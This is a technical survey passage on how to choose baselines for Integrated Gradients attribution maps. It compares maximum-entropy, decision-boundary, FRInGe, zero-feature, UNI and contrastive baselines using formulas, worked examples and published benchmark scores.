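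*FRInGe* gives a ResNet-18 example in which a search simply followed the gradient towards an undecided prediction. The prediction's entropy changed substantially, but the image still looked similar to the original.

Tan's definition would accept such a picture if the model's output for it became uniform, even though any viewer could still recognise the object. Sundararajan and colleagues asked for an absence of signal as well as a low score because of this same danger. If the search started from the photograph being explained, the baseline would also retain nearly all of that photograph's information.

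Lerma and Lucas start from a black image instead and change it as little as possible. Their search minimises

$$\lambda\,L_{\text{out}} + (1-\lambda)\,L_0$$

The first term measures how far the output is from equal probabilities, and the second measures how far the pixels have moved from the original baseline. With λ = 0.9, the first term had most of the weight. The resulting pixel values lay between −5.0 and 5.25 on the scale from 0 to 255, so the image still looked black, although some values were slightly below zero and therefore invalid. The class probabilities now ranged from 0.0001 to 0.0036, and matchstick no longer led.

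A change that viewers can't see was enough to turn a black image for which the network clearly favoured some classes into one that leaves it nearly undecided. This supports Tan's point that a viewer's judgement is a poor guide to the model's. But the adjusted image would hardly help with attribution disappearance. A black pixel on the killer whale would differ from the adjusted image by at most 2% of the brightness range, so IG would still give the pixel almost no attribution unless the slopes were very steep.

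Lerma and Lucas tested the adjusted baseline on a single photograph, using their own heat-map method, which applies the idea of IG to a hidden layer. The adjustment barely changed the maps. They also note that the search can aim for unequal probabilities, which would suit cases like the rare disease.

### The nearest undecided input

One way to choose between many undecided baselines is to take the one closest to the input being explained. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues included such a baseline in *Best of both worlds* (2021), before Tan's paper appeared. They explain predictions through concepts such as "striped", and their baseline is a set of activations in a hidden layer rather than an image. They call the idea of an uninformative baseline "fuzzy" and list several definitions, including black, white, noise and the average image. Their entropy-maximising baseline is the nearest set of activations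 with an undecided output. The printed formula has a sign error, because it adds the entropy to a quantity that the search minimises instead of subtracting it, but their later derivation uses the correct point.

A simple model shows what this choice does. Let z = w·x + c be a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and let the probability be σ(z), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The model is undecided where z = 0. If we ignore the limits of the valid range, the nearest such point and the resulting attributions are

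$$x' = x - \frac{z}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_i = \frac{w_i^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\left(\sigma(z) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The second formula is a special case of one that Schrouff and colleagues derive for concepts. Each feature's share depends only on its weight, so a feature that the model uses no longer disappears from the attribution because of its colour. The only exception is an input for which the model's prediction is already undecided, because there is no preference to explain.

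A drawback of the nearest undecided baseline is that the resulting map hardly describes the input. For the model z = x_1 + x_2 − 1, a baseline of zeros gives most of the attribution to x_1 when the input is (1, 0.2) and to x_2 when it is (0.2, 1). The nearest undecided baseline gives both inputs the same map, with half of the total for each feature. It also never gives a feature a negative attribution when the prediction is positive, so the map can't show evidence against the prediction.

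Restricting the baseline to valid pixel values makes some pixels disappear from the attribution again. If a pixel is already black and only darkening it further would make the model less certain, the nearest valid baseline leaves it black and its attribution is zero. Black pixels that support the prediction can still receive attribution, because the search brightens them.

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* recommends a similar baseline for networks with two classes. It should lie on the decision boundary, where both classes have a probability of 0.5, within the range of the training data, and as close as possible to the explained input. The paper's search method, Informed Baseline Search, works as follows:

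1. Start from an example of one class.
2. Pick a random example of the class that the network currently considers less likely, and move towards it. The step is larger the further the probability is from 0.5.
3. Repeat until the probability is 0.5, within a small tolerance.

The user runs the search many times and picks the boundary point nearest to the input being explained. Moving towards real examples is meant to keep the search near the data. But each boundary point is a blend of training examples, so with photographs it again looks like a double exposure. This may matter less for brain scans, which researchers can align with one another.

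An experiment on synthetic data with two and three features compared a nearby boundary point with a distant one as baselines. The nearby baseline gave only positive attributions, while the distant one gave both positive and negative ones. The network was undecided at both points, so this is experimental evidence that, as in the running example, requiring an undecided prediction does not determine a unique baseline.

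The paper's argument that the nearest boundary point ensures positive attributions holds for the simple model above, but in a curved network it holds only close to the boundary. At the nearest point, the line to the input runs in the direction of the gradient, so every feature's contribution starts out positive or zero. Further along the line, the gradient can change direction and contributions can become negative. The paper recommends looking at the difference factor and the accumulated gradients separately, because their product hides the direction of a feature's effect.

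With image networks, the nearest boundary point may be an imperceptibly altered copy of the photograph. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) uses this kind of baseline deliberately. Its method, Boundary-based Integrated Gradients, runs IG from the nearest adversarial example, an input altered just enough to change the predicted class. The resemblance is not a problem there, because the method aims to describe the boundaries around the input. But a near-copy is among the worst choices for representing missing information, because it keeps almost all the information in the original image.

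When there are many classes, a baseline on the boundary between two of them also leaves the prediction much less undecided than equal probabilities for all classes would. If a network with 1,000 classes gives two of them 0.5 each, the other 998 get zero, and the entropy is 0.69, compared with a maximum of 6.91.

Even with two classes, a prediction of 0.5 may not be neutral. Izzo and colleagues let the people who use the model set a "neutrality value", the prediction at which their decision would change. For instance, a lender that rejects applicants with a default risk above 10% is undecided at 10%. The baseline then depends on how people use the model, whereas maximum entropy always selects equal probabilities.

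### FRInGe and its hidden endpoint

FRInGe (Fisher–Rao Integrated Gradients) is designed to avoid the choice of a baseline image. Its reference is instead the prediction that gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The method first computes a path from the current prediction to this reference, then searches for images whose predictions follow that path.

To plan the route, FRInGe takes the square root of each probability. The squares of these roots add up to 1, so every prediction corresponds to a point on a sphere. The route is the shortest arc between the two points:

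$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{p} + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{q}$$

Here p is the current prediction, q is the uniform one and θ is the angle between the two points. Squaring the entries of s(α) turns them back into probabilities. With two classes and a prediction of 0.9 to 0.1, the halfway point is about 0.72 to 0.28, while the ordinary average is 0.70 to 0.30. This arc is the shortest path under the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

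FRInGe divides the arc into waypoints. Starting from the explained image, it repeatedly changes the pixels to bring the prediction closer to the next waypoint. Each step accounts for how much different pixel changes affect the prediction, and limits how far both the prediction and the pixels can move. Two smoothness terms penalize speckled changes. FRInGe then adds up the gradients of the class score along this path of images, as IG does along its straight line.

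The researchers compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six ImageNet networks and about 1,000 images. Their main score, MAS-Insertion, starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. A map scores well if the network's confidence returns quickly and in proportion to the attribution restored. FRInGe had the highest average of the eleven methods on every network except VGG-19. The table also includes a version of FRInGe without the smoothness terms.

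| Network | IG | Blur IG | FRInGe without smoothing | FRInGe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.443 | 0.577 | 0.399 | 0.597 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.516 | 0.619 | 0.477 | 0.648 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.577 | 0.662 | 0.554 | 0.679 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.588 | 0.666 | 0.581 | 0.691 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.673 | 0.735 | 0.681 | 0.761 |
| VGG-19 | 0.479 | 0.596 | 0.413 | 0.588 |

FRInGe targets the same undecided prediction with or without smoothing, but without it the method scores below ordinary IG on five of the six networks. The researchers tuned the two versions separately, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but it suggests that much of FRInGe's advantage comes from smoothing. The scores are therefore weak evidence that a baseline with an undecided prediction is better. On simpler scores that depend only on how pixels are ranked, Blur IG did best among the methods from other researchers and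 usually beat FRInGe.

FRInGe is also slow, taking 55 seconds to produce an explanation for ResNet-18, compared with 2.9 seconds for IG with 300 steps. A faster variant, FRInGe-B, considers only the explained class against all others combined. It is designed to reduce the explained class's probability to 1/K, without making the other classes equally likely. The model could therefore still confidently assign the final image to another class, such as "goose" when the original image shows a duck.

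The path has to end at some image, x_T, and this image is FRInGe's baseline in all but name. Apart from numerical error, the attributions add up to

$$\sum_i A_i = F(x) - F(x_T)$$

where F is the score of the explained class. The paper writes the endpoint as x_T(x), which makes its dependence on the explained image explicit. The search starts from that image and stops after a planned number of steps, so two images generally lead to two different endpoints.

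The model's prediction at the endpoint is often far from undecided. For ResNet-50, its average distance from the uniform prediction was 2.4, on a scale where complete certainty would be 6.91. This is equivalent to a prediction spread evenly over about 88 of the 1,000 classes. ResNet-18 came much closer to uniform, with the equivalent of about 860 classes. These runs did not use the limit on pixel changes, which made the sums more accurate but tended to leave the endpoint further from uniform.

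Even a baseline with a perfectly uniform prediction would not determine the total attribution. Probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, so two classes with scores of 2 and 2 give the same 50–50 prediction as two classes with scores of 5 and 5. If the image being explained has a class score of 7, the attributions add up to 5 (7 − 2) in the first case and 2 (7 − 5) in the second.

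The endpoint can also keep much of the original picture. In the ResNet-18 example, smoothing concentrated the changes on parts of the object. The search without smoothing or any correction for the network's sensitivity left the whole photograph looking almost the same. How much of the picture remains therefore depends on settings such as the smoothing strength and the step limits, which the researchers tuned separately for each network.

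## Baselines that empty the model's features or unlearn the image

Requiring an undecided prediction constrains only a classifier's output. A photograph of a cat next to a dog could split the prediction evenly between the two classes even though the network strongly detects both animals. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter condition, that the network detects nothing in the baseline image. Choi and colleagues' method, UNI, makes the network worse at recognising the explained image, then looks for an input to which the original network responds as the worsened network responds to the explained image. The two groups also disagree about whether a baseline should depend on the explained image.

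### An image with no active features

An image classifier first converts an image u into a list of features h(u). ResNet50, a common ImageNet network, has 2,048 of them. Its last layer then computes the class scores as weighted sums of the features, plus a constant for each class, called a bias:

$$s(u) = W\,h(u) + c$$

If every feature is zero, the image contributes nothing to the scores and only the biases c remain. Picard and colleagues search for such an image by minimising the total squared size of the features:

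$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\,\big\lVert h\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\rVert_2^2, \qquad x' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi^*})$$

The search represents the image as a sum of striped patterns, like those in the analysis of blur. Each pattern has a magnitude r, which sets its contrast, and a phase φ, which sets its position. The inverse Fourier transform, ℱ⁻¹, adds the patterns into an image. The search fixes the magnitudes at the dataset's average and changes only the phases, so the result has a natural balance of broad shapes and fine detail. The technique comes from feature visualisation, where researchers normally use it to find images that activate a feature strongly.

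Each network needs only one search, which produces a single baseline that can be used for every image. Picard and colleagues made baselines for nine ImageNet networks and found that they varied widely with the architecture, the training data and the way the developers had altered the training images. They conclude that no single image can be empty for every network.

A baseline that empties the features suits ResNets best. Their last features are averages of activations that cannot be negative, so a zero means that the feature was inactive everywhere in the image. Vision transformers usually normalise their last features to a fixed spread, so a zero doesn't mean that a feature is absent, and in general no image can bring all the features to zero.

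When all features are zero, the prediction depends on the biases, so it is undecided, with equal probability for every class, only if the biases are equal. Unequal biases could help in cases like the rare disease, because they could encode how common each class is. But training does not guarantee this, because few training images, if any, have all their features at zero.

### Empty features in the running example

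The model f = max(0, b − o) has a single feature, which is zero whenever the object is at least as bright as the background. The black, white, fully blurred and Maximum Distance baselines all meet this condition, but their attributions to the object range from −0.05 to 0.95. Requiring only that a baseline zero the feature therefore doesn't determine the explanation any better than requiring an undecided prediction did.

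The fixed magnitudes narrow the choice of baseline. An image of two values has only two patterns, the sum of the values and the difference between them, and the phases decide only which value is larger. Suppose the sum averages 1 over the dataset and the size of the difference averages 0.5. The baseline must then be (0.75, 0.25) or (0.25, 0.75), and the feature is empty only when the object is brighter, with o' = 0.75 and b' = 0.25. In this example, the baseline contains no information about the explained image. With this baseline, IG gives 0.44 to the object and 0.41 to the background, close to the result with the Maximum Distance baseline.

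The variant f = |b − o| needs two features, one for each direction of contrast. Both are zero only for an image in a single shade, but the fixed magnitudes require a contrast of 0.5, so the model's output at the baseline is 0.5. The attributions (0.18 and 0.17) explain only the remaining 0.35. A real network has far more freedom, but the same conflict can stop the search before the features reach zero. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that such a search may miss the best solution.

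Picard and colleagues designed the baseline to replace pixels in ablation tests, not for IG. They had found that the choice of replacement changed which attribution methods ranked best. They suggest that the baseline could also help attribution methods that mask parts of the image. In IG it would act like one fixed noise image, and the pixels that lose their attribution would be scattered across the map.

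### Removing information without leaving the data

Picard and colleagues want a baseline to remove as much information as possible without making the image too unlike the training data. They measure removal by how much the class scores shrink as the baseline replaces more of the image. They measure unlikeness by the distance from the altered image to its nearest training image, using the network's features rather than pixels because they want to know what is unusual for the network.

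They applied both measures to eleven existing baselines. Six ignore the explained image:

- black
- a random colour
- the dataset's mean colour
- the dataset's median colour
- uniform noise
- normally distributed noise

The other five use the image itself. They fill the region with the image's average colour, shuffle its pixels across the whole image or within a small area, or scramble either the magnitudes or the phases of its striped patterns.

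None of the eleven baselines both removed information and stayed close to the training data. Those that lowered the scores most also pushed the images furthest from the data. The zero-feature baseline removed information more effectively while staying closer to the data. The comparison did not include the Maximum Distance baseline or Gaussian blur, so it doesn't show how either would perform.

The zero-feature baseline also has a built-in advantage on both measures. If the search succeeds in emptying the features, the scores equal the biases and contain no evidence from the image. As Picard and colleagues point out, the distance to the nearest training image is then the length of the shortest feature vector in the training set. This limits the distance, but an image in which the network detects nothing may still be quite unlike any photograph. Measuring the distance in an earlier layer, which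 the search did not target directly, would be a more independent check.

### Baselines that the network still classifies

Picard and colleagues argue that an image made only of baseline values should give almost equal scores to all classes. To test this, they fed eight baselines to ResNet50V2, a later version of ResNet50, and recorded its five most probable classes for each. The network classified several of them with high confidence. The paper is inconsistent about how many, giving most in the main text and some in the appendix.

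This is stronger evidence against using seemingly empty images as baselines than the VGG19 result of Lerma and Lucas, where no class scored above 0.076 for a black image. When the model confidently classifies the baseline, IG's attributions partly describe the difference between two classes, as with the lemons and the ping-pong balls. But the finding concerns particular networks and images.

### How UNI makes its baseline

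Choi and colleagues require a baseline to be specific to the image, exclude the features the model relies on, and give the model less evidence than the original image does. Their method has three steps.

1. **Unlearn the image.** Training adjusts a network's parameters θ to reduce its loss, a measure of its error. UNI takes one step in the opposite direction for the explained image x and its label y:

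$$\hat\theta = \theta + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(F(x;\theta),y)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L(F(x;\theta),y)\rVert}$$

2. **Match the outputs.** UNI returns to the original network and looks for a small change δ to the image that makes its prediction resemble the unlearned network's prediction for the unchanged image. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two sets of probabilities are the same:

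$$D_{KL}\big(F(x;\hat\theta)\,\big\Vert\,F(x+\delta;\theta)\big)$$

3. **Run IG.** The baseline is x' = x + δ, and IG uses the original network along a straight line from x' to x.

In the experiments, the unlearning step has length η = 1. The matching takes ten steps of size 0.1, and after each one UNI rescales δ to a Euclidean length of ε = 0.25. IG then uses 15 blends.

"Unlearning" is a loose name for the first step. Choi and colleagues note that provably exact unlearning requires retraining the whole network, and that their step only approximates it. They also use ImageNet test images, which were not in the training data, so the network had never learned those particular images. The step makes the network worse at recognising the image, probably by weakening general knowledge about its class.

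### The baseline is almost the same photograph

If a change of total length 0.25 is spread over all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, its root-mean-square size per value is

$$\frac{0.25}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.00064$$

With pixel values from 0 to 1, this change is about a sixth of one brightness level on the usual 256-level scale. If the length refers to pixel values after the standard ImageNet scaling, which divides them by roughly 0.225, the change is even smaller. In a larger image, the same length would also mean a smaller change per pixel.

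Saving the baseline as an ordinary image file would undo most of the change, because the file rounds each value to a whole brightness level. A value has to move by at least half a level to survive rounding, and a change with a total length of 0.25 can move at most about 11% of the values that far. If the change is spread evenly, rounding restores the original photograph exactly.

Choi and colleagues found that the image and baseline differ by only 0.014 to 0.025 on average under LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that is zero for identical images. The network's confidence still fell by 70% to 95%, depending on the architecture. They also tried UNI on three language models, which represent each piece of text as a list of numbers. When they converted the baseline back to the nearest pieces of text, they got the original input.

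Choi and colleagues write that UNI can erase or hide important features. That can be true only of the features' effect on the network, because UNI changes the image too little to hide them from a viewer. Changing every value in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels by 0.5 would take a change of length about 8.7, which is 35 times the limit. The UNI baseline therefore resembles an adversarial example.

The baseline may not leave the prediction undecided either. The search matches all of the unlearned network's class probabilities, and nothing in the procedure makes those uniform. If the probability of "tabby cat" falls from 0.9 to 0.16, most of the lost probability could go to "Egyptian cat".

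### What a nearby baseline does to the map

The difference factor is now −δ_i, so each pixel's weight depends on how the search changed it and not on its colour. Suppose that the output is nearly linear over this short distance and that δ points in the direction that lowers it fastest. If g is the gradient, the attributions are

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{g_i^2}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

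A black pixel therefore keeps its attribution if the network is sensitive to it, which fixes attribution disappearance. In the running example, the search would brighten the object and darken the background by equal amounts, giving both the same attribution whatever their shades, as long as the object stays darker than the background. But as with the nearest undecided baseline, the map mainly describes the network's sensitivity around the image and can hardly show evidence against the prediction.

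Choi and colleagues count needing only one blend, instead of 15 or 30, as an advantage of UNI's maps. In their formula, the single blend is the input itself, so the map is the gradient at the input multiplied by −δ. That gradient can be misleading, as with the reflex camera. Multiplying by −δ may help, but the attributions leave out what happens as the object's features appear.

### UNI's scores

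Choi and colleagues score UNI on path monotonicity, the rank correlation already reported for Blur IG. They also report MuFidelity, the correlation between the total attribution of random sets of pixels and the change in confidence when each set is replaced. The table gives means and spreads for UNI, IG and Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), which integrates gradients between the image and adversarial examples.

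| Network | Monotonicity, UNI | Monotonicity, IG | MuFidelity, UNI | MuFidelity, IG | MuFidelity, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.97 ± 0.222 | 0.69 ± 0.460 | 0.12 ± 0.124 | 0.06 ± 0.068 | 0.10 ± 0.110 |
| EfficientNet-v2-s | 0.95 ± 0.258 | 0.28 ± 0.615 | 0.06 ± 0.046 | 0.05 ± 0.043 | 0.06 ± 0.045 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.99 ± 0.121 | 0.76 ± 0.379 | 0.16 ± 0.115 | 0.11 ± 0.086 | 0.17 ± 0.131 |
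| VGG-16 | 0.94 ± 0.286 | 0.69 ± 0.474 | 0.18 ± 0.141 | 0.08 ± 0.066 | 0.14 ± 0.104 |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.89 ± 0.396 | 0.71 ± 0.399 | 0.15 ± 0.114 | 0.10 ± 0.074 | 0.14 ± 0.104 |
| Swin-T | 0.97 ± 0.189 | 0.88 ± 0.326 | 0.13 ± 0.100 | 0.09 ± 0.071 | 0.13 ± 0.102 |

The model's confidence almost always rises along UNI's path from the baseline to the image. The ResNet-18 figures are roughly what we would get if confidence rose at every step for 98 or 99 images in 100 and fell at every step for the rest. But UNI picks a low-confidence baseline very close to the image, which leaves little distance over which confidence could fall. Most successful adversarial examples would probably score well on monotonicity too, so a high score is weak evidence that the baseline lacks features.

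The MuFidelity scores are less decisive. UNI beats IG on all six networks, but AGI matches UNI on two and beats it on ConvNeXt-T, where Guided IG scores highest at 0.18. The spreads are also almost as large as the averages. UNI's higher average may be reliable over many images, but it does not mean that UNI gives the better map for any particular image.

Choi and colleagues average the absolute values of the correlations, so a map that predicts the effects backwards scores as well as one that predicts them correctly. If the signed correlations followed a bell curve centred on zero, the mean of their absolute values would be about 1.3 times the standard deviation of those absolute values. For UNI, this ratio is between 1.28 and 1.39 on five of the six networks. The published scores are therefore consistent with random signs, but they don't prove that the signs are random, because other distributions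 could produce the same ratio.

They also tested whether small image changes that don't alter the predicted class could disrupt the maps. On ResNet-18, the rank correlation between the maps before and after the attack was 0.271 for UNI and 0.088 for IG. Both are low, though UNI's maps clearly changed less. The printed results for ResNet-18 and Swin-T are identical for every method, which looks like a copying error, so the test probably covers five networks rather than six.

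### The result of Srinivas and Fleuret

To justify keeping the baseline close to the image, Choi and colleagues cite an impossibility result by Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. It applies to piecewise-linear models, which divide the possible inputs into regions and use a separate linear formula in each:

$$f(x) = w_k\cdot x + b_k \quad \text{for } x \text{ in region } U_k$$

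Networks built from common ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, have this form before their scores become probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret consider two properties of a map S(x) that gives one number per feature.

- **Weak dependence:** within a region U_k, the map is the same for every input and depends only on w_k and b_k.
- **Completeness with a baseline:** there is a function that recovers f(x) − f(x') from the two inputs and their maps, for every model and every pair of inputs. The function must actually use S(x).

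This version of completeness is broader than IG's because the recovery rule doesn't have to be a sum. No map can have both properties for piecewise-linear models in general.

The proof is a counting argument. With D features, the formula in each region has D + 1 numbers (D weights and one bias), but the map has only D. If the map changes continuously with the weights and bias, different formulas must therefore share the same map, so no rule can recover the correct output from the map for all of them. Without continuity, the map's D numbers could encode all D + 1.

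Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a two-feature model that equals x_1 + 3x_2 when both features are at most 1, and 3x_1 + x_2 when both are above 1. The next table compares IG from their baseline of (0, 0) with IG from a baseline 0.1 below the input in each feature, which we calculated ourselves.

| Input | IG from (0, 0) | IG from the nearby baseline |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 3.5) | (0.3, 0.1) |
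| (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (0.3, 0.1) |
| (4, 4) | (10, 6) | (0.3, 0.1) |

All three inputs lie in the region where the model is three times as sensitive to x_1 as to x_2. With the baseline (0, 0), IG ranks x_2 higher for the first input, ranks the two features equally for the second, and ranks x_1 higher for the third. Attributions from the nearby baseline reflect the local weights for all three inputs, but at (2, 2) they account for only 0.4 of an output of 8.

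Choi and colleagues write that the two properties are compatible only if the image and the baseline lie in the same region. But in the proof, Srinivas and Fleuret also exempt linear models and piecewise-linear models without bias terms, such as bias-free ReLU networks. They call all these exceptions corner cases, and standard image networks have biases.

The result also does not establish that UNI has both properties. A large network can have many regions within a distance of 0.25, so a nearby baseline may still lie in a different one. Even within one region, IG gives w_i(x_i − x'_i), which stays constant only if the baseline moves with the image. UNI's baseline roughly does this when δ follows the local gradient, which is a better argument for an image-specific baseline than closeness alone. However, UNI explains probabilities, which are not piecewise linear.

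Srinivas and Fleuret drew a different conclusion from their result. They gave up the requirement that a map assign all the importance to input features, and also gave scores to the network's biases. For a ReLU network, these scores add up exactly to the output without any baseline:

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f(x)\cdot x + \nabla_b f(x)\cdot b$$

In the saturated example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, their method attributes the whole output to the constant 1 at the start of the formula. This avoids choosing a baseline, but it is less informative than IG for a user who wants to know which pixels mattered.

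### Should the baseline depend on the image?

Picard and colleagues argue for image-independent baselines with the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. An ablation test might fill removed areas using a generative model, which produces content to match the surroundings. If the test removes the snow, the generative model fills the area with more snow, so the classifier's evidence remains. If the test removes the dog, the generative model puts snow there too, which adds evidence. Picard and colleagues also show two very different masks that led a generative model to reconstruct images with the same content, so the test would score both masks alike.

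The example also counts against the Blurred baseline, since a blurred snowfield is still a large white area. It doesn't apply directly to UNI, because UNI's search lowers the network's confidence even though the snow remains visible. But Picard and colleagues' broader objection, that a baseline generated from an image still contains information about it, does apply to UNI, whose baseline contains nearly all of that information.

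Choi and colleagues object that fixed baselines add assumptions, for example that dark pixels are unimportant. They want to adapt the baseline to each combination of task, model and image. The zero-feature baseline adapts only to the model, so it still has a blind value at every position. UNI avoids blind values tied to colour, but only by deriving the baseline from the image.

The two baselines are therefore uninformative in different senses, which we can compare using Tan's distinction between viewers, data and model.

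| Uninformative to | Zero-feature baseline | UNI baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Human viewers | Not blank, but shows nothing of the explained image | No, it looks like the explained image |
| The data | Partly, since its magnitudes are the dataset's average | No, it is a near-copy of one image |
| The model | Yes, if the features reach zero and the biases are similar | Partly, since it weakens the predicted class but may favour another |

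The two groups disagree partly because they have different uses in mind. In an ablation test, replacing pixels with UNI's values would leave the photograph looking the same, so any change in the prediction would reflect the network's sensitivity to tiny alterations. In IG, a zero-feature baseline would bring back long paths through blends of two unrelated images, which UNI was designed to avoid. Picard and colleagues consider current image-dependent baselines too unreliable for testing attribution methods, but expect that researchers could develop better ones.

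## Baselines as a chosen comparison rather than an absence

The baselines described so far are meant to represent missing information, either for a human viewer or for the network. Some researchers instead treat the baseline as one side of a comparison that the user chooses. An attribution then explains why the network produced this output rather than the one it produces for the baseline. On this contrastive view, a baseline can be full of information, as long as the user cares about the comparison.

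### Every attribution divides up a difference

The main argument comes from completeness. IG's attributions add up to f(x) − f(x'), so they always explain how one output differs from another.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, show that attributions depend on the chosen baseline even for very simple models. In a linear model with no constant term, a feature's weight times its value is its contribution relative to a baseline of zero. If the baseline is the average input, the attributions describe the effect of departing from the average.

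This argument shows that attributions are relative to a baseline, but not that all baselines are equally useful. Someone could accept it and still look for one baseline that suits most purposes.

Merrick and Taly (2019) state the contrastive view most clearly, in *The Explanation Game*. Taly also co-invented IG, which was originally meant to use a baseline without any signal. Merrick and Taly use Shapley values and fill in absent features from a reference input, which serves as the baseline. They note that in other methods the reference is meant to be neutral and "informationless", whereas they let the user pick any reference and interpret the result relative to it. For example, if grading software gives a student's work a B+, they suggest comparing it with work that received an A−, the next grade up, instead of with all submissions.

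They base this partly on research in cognitive psychology, which found that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a review of the social sciences that similarly found that people explain things to each other through contrasts.

Merrick and Taly describe a rejected loan applicant with a predicted default risk of 0.28. When the applicant was compared with all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each got an attribution of 0.00. When the comparison was with accepted applicants only, whose average risk was 0.05, the same features got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. An applicant who wants to know what separates them from successful applicants would learn little from the first comparison.

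Random values are not a neutral reference. One model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The person whose prediction was being explained had no capital gains, like over 90% of the people in the data. When Merrick and Taly drew reference values uniformly from the whole range, almost every reference had capital gains, so the person was in effect compared with people who had large investment profits. Capital gains received −0.79, nearly all of the attribution.

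### Four questions about one temperature map

Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network on simulated maps of the Earth's yearly temperature. The network had to predict the global mean temperature averaged over many simulations, which required separating lasting warming from year-to-year variation. For one simulated map of 2022, it predicted 15.4°C. They explained this prediction with four baselines.

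| Baseline map | Output at the baseline | Total to explain | Where most of the attribution fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | 15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Land and mid-latitude oceans, including the Himalayas |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Most of the globe, especially the Himalayas and eastern Asia |

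With the zero baseline, the map shows which regions account for the Earth not being at 0°C, and the heat of the tropics dominates. With the 1850–1880 baseline, it shows which regions account for 2022 being warmer than the late nineteenth century. The Himalayas matter a great deal in this second comparison but little in the first.

The attribution maps do not simply reproduce the differences between the inputs. The tropical Pacific had a large difference factor because the 2025 input map contained a strong El Niño-type pattern there, but the region received little attribution. The researchers infer that the network had learned to ignore this natural variation.

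### Tumour slides compared with healthy tissue

*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) explains the predictions of networks that classify microscope slides of tissue. Software cuts each slide into patches and converts each patch into a list of learned features. To explain a tumour prediction, the method uses patches from non-tumour slides as the baseline.

They reject the usual options. A list of zeros may be out-of-distribution or have an unintended meaning, because zero in a learned feature does not stand for a blank patch. The dataset's mean favours the most common class. Random patches may come from the same class as the slide being explained, which weakens the contrast.

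Their method, CIG, also changes what IG explains. It replaces the output with the squared distance between the current class scores and those at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{CIG}_i = \lVert f(x) - f(x')\rVert^2$$

This total is never negative, so it shows how far the scores moved but not towards which class. CIG weights slopes by how far the scores have already moved, so slopes late in the path count more. In a linear model with a single score, CIG is the IG map multiplied by f(x) − f(x'), so any advantage over IG must come from nonlinearity or from combining several scores.

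To test the maps, the researchers started with patches from the opposite class, added the highest-ranked patches from the slide being explained, and recorded how soon the network predicted the right label. On breast cancer slides, CIG scored 0.950 and IG scored 0.891 with a classifier called CLAM. With a simpler classifier, the scores were almost equal (0.965 and 0.962).

IG and CIG used the same baselines, so these results do not show that opposite-class baselines are better. A plain gradient, which needs no baseline, scored 0.893 with CLAM, so the contrastive baseline gave ordinary IG no visible advantage on this test.

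### The nearest image of another class

Shih and colleagues' GANMEX compares an image with the most similar realistic image of a class that the user names. If the user asks why a handwritten digit is a 0 and not a 6, the ideal baseline keeps the shared C-shaped stroke, erases the top right and closes the lower loop. The search balances three requirements:

$$x' = \arg\min_u \big(\lVert x-u\rVert - \log R(u) - \log S_t(u)\big)$$

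The first term keeps the baseline close to the input. R(u) is the probability that u is a realistic image, and S_t(u) is the classifier's probability for the target class t. An image generator learns to approximate this search, and its training uses the classifier being explained.

A simpler approach would keep a zero baseline and attribute the difference between the two class scores. Shih and colleagues argue that this fails because the score for "6" probably stays near zero from a blank image to an image of a 0, so subtracting it changes little. In their examples, the zero-baseline maps hardly changed with the target class. They also tried the nearest training image, but it was usually too different from the input. Averages over random images of the target class produced noisy maps.

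The numerical test used photographs made by pasting objects onto scenes, so the part that distinguished two classes was known. The score is the average attribution in the shared part divided by the average attribution in the differing part, and a lower score is better.

| What differs | Zero baseline | Nearest training image | Average over target class | GANMEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.711 | 0.850 | 0.610 | 0.459 |
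| Scene | 2.440 | 1.254 | 1.074 | 1.027 |

GANMEX did best in both cases, although when the scenes differed, the shared object still got slightly more attribution per pixel than the scene. The test also favours GANMEX, because if the generator copies the shared part exactly, the difference factor there is zero whatever the classifier does. The score therefore partly measures the quality of the generated image.

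GANMEX treats attribution disappearance, usually considered a flaw, as correct. The stroke shared by the 0 and the 6 should get no attribution, because it doesn't help to tell them apart. By the same reasoning, the killer whale's black back should get zero attribution when the baseline is a black image.

### No obvious null state in a chaotic system

Many systems have no state that looks empty the way a black image does. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to make short-term forecasts of the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations from early research on chaos. The system's state consists of three values, which together trace an unpredictable path around two lobes shaped like butterfly wings.

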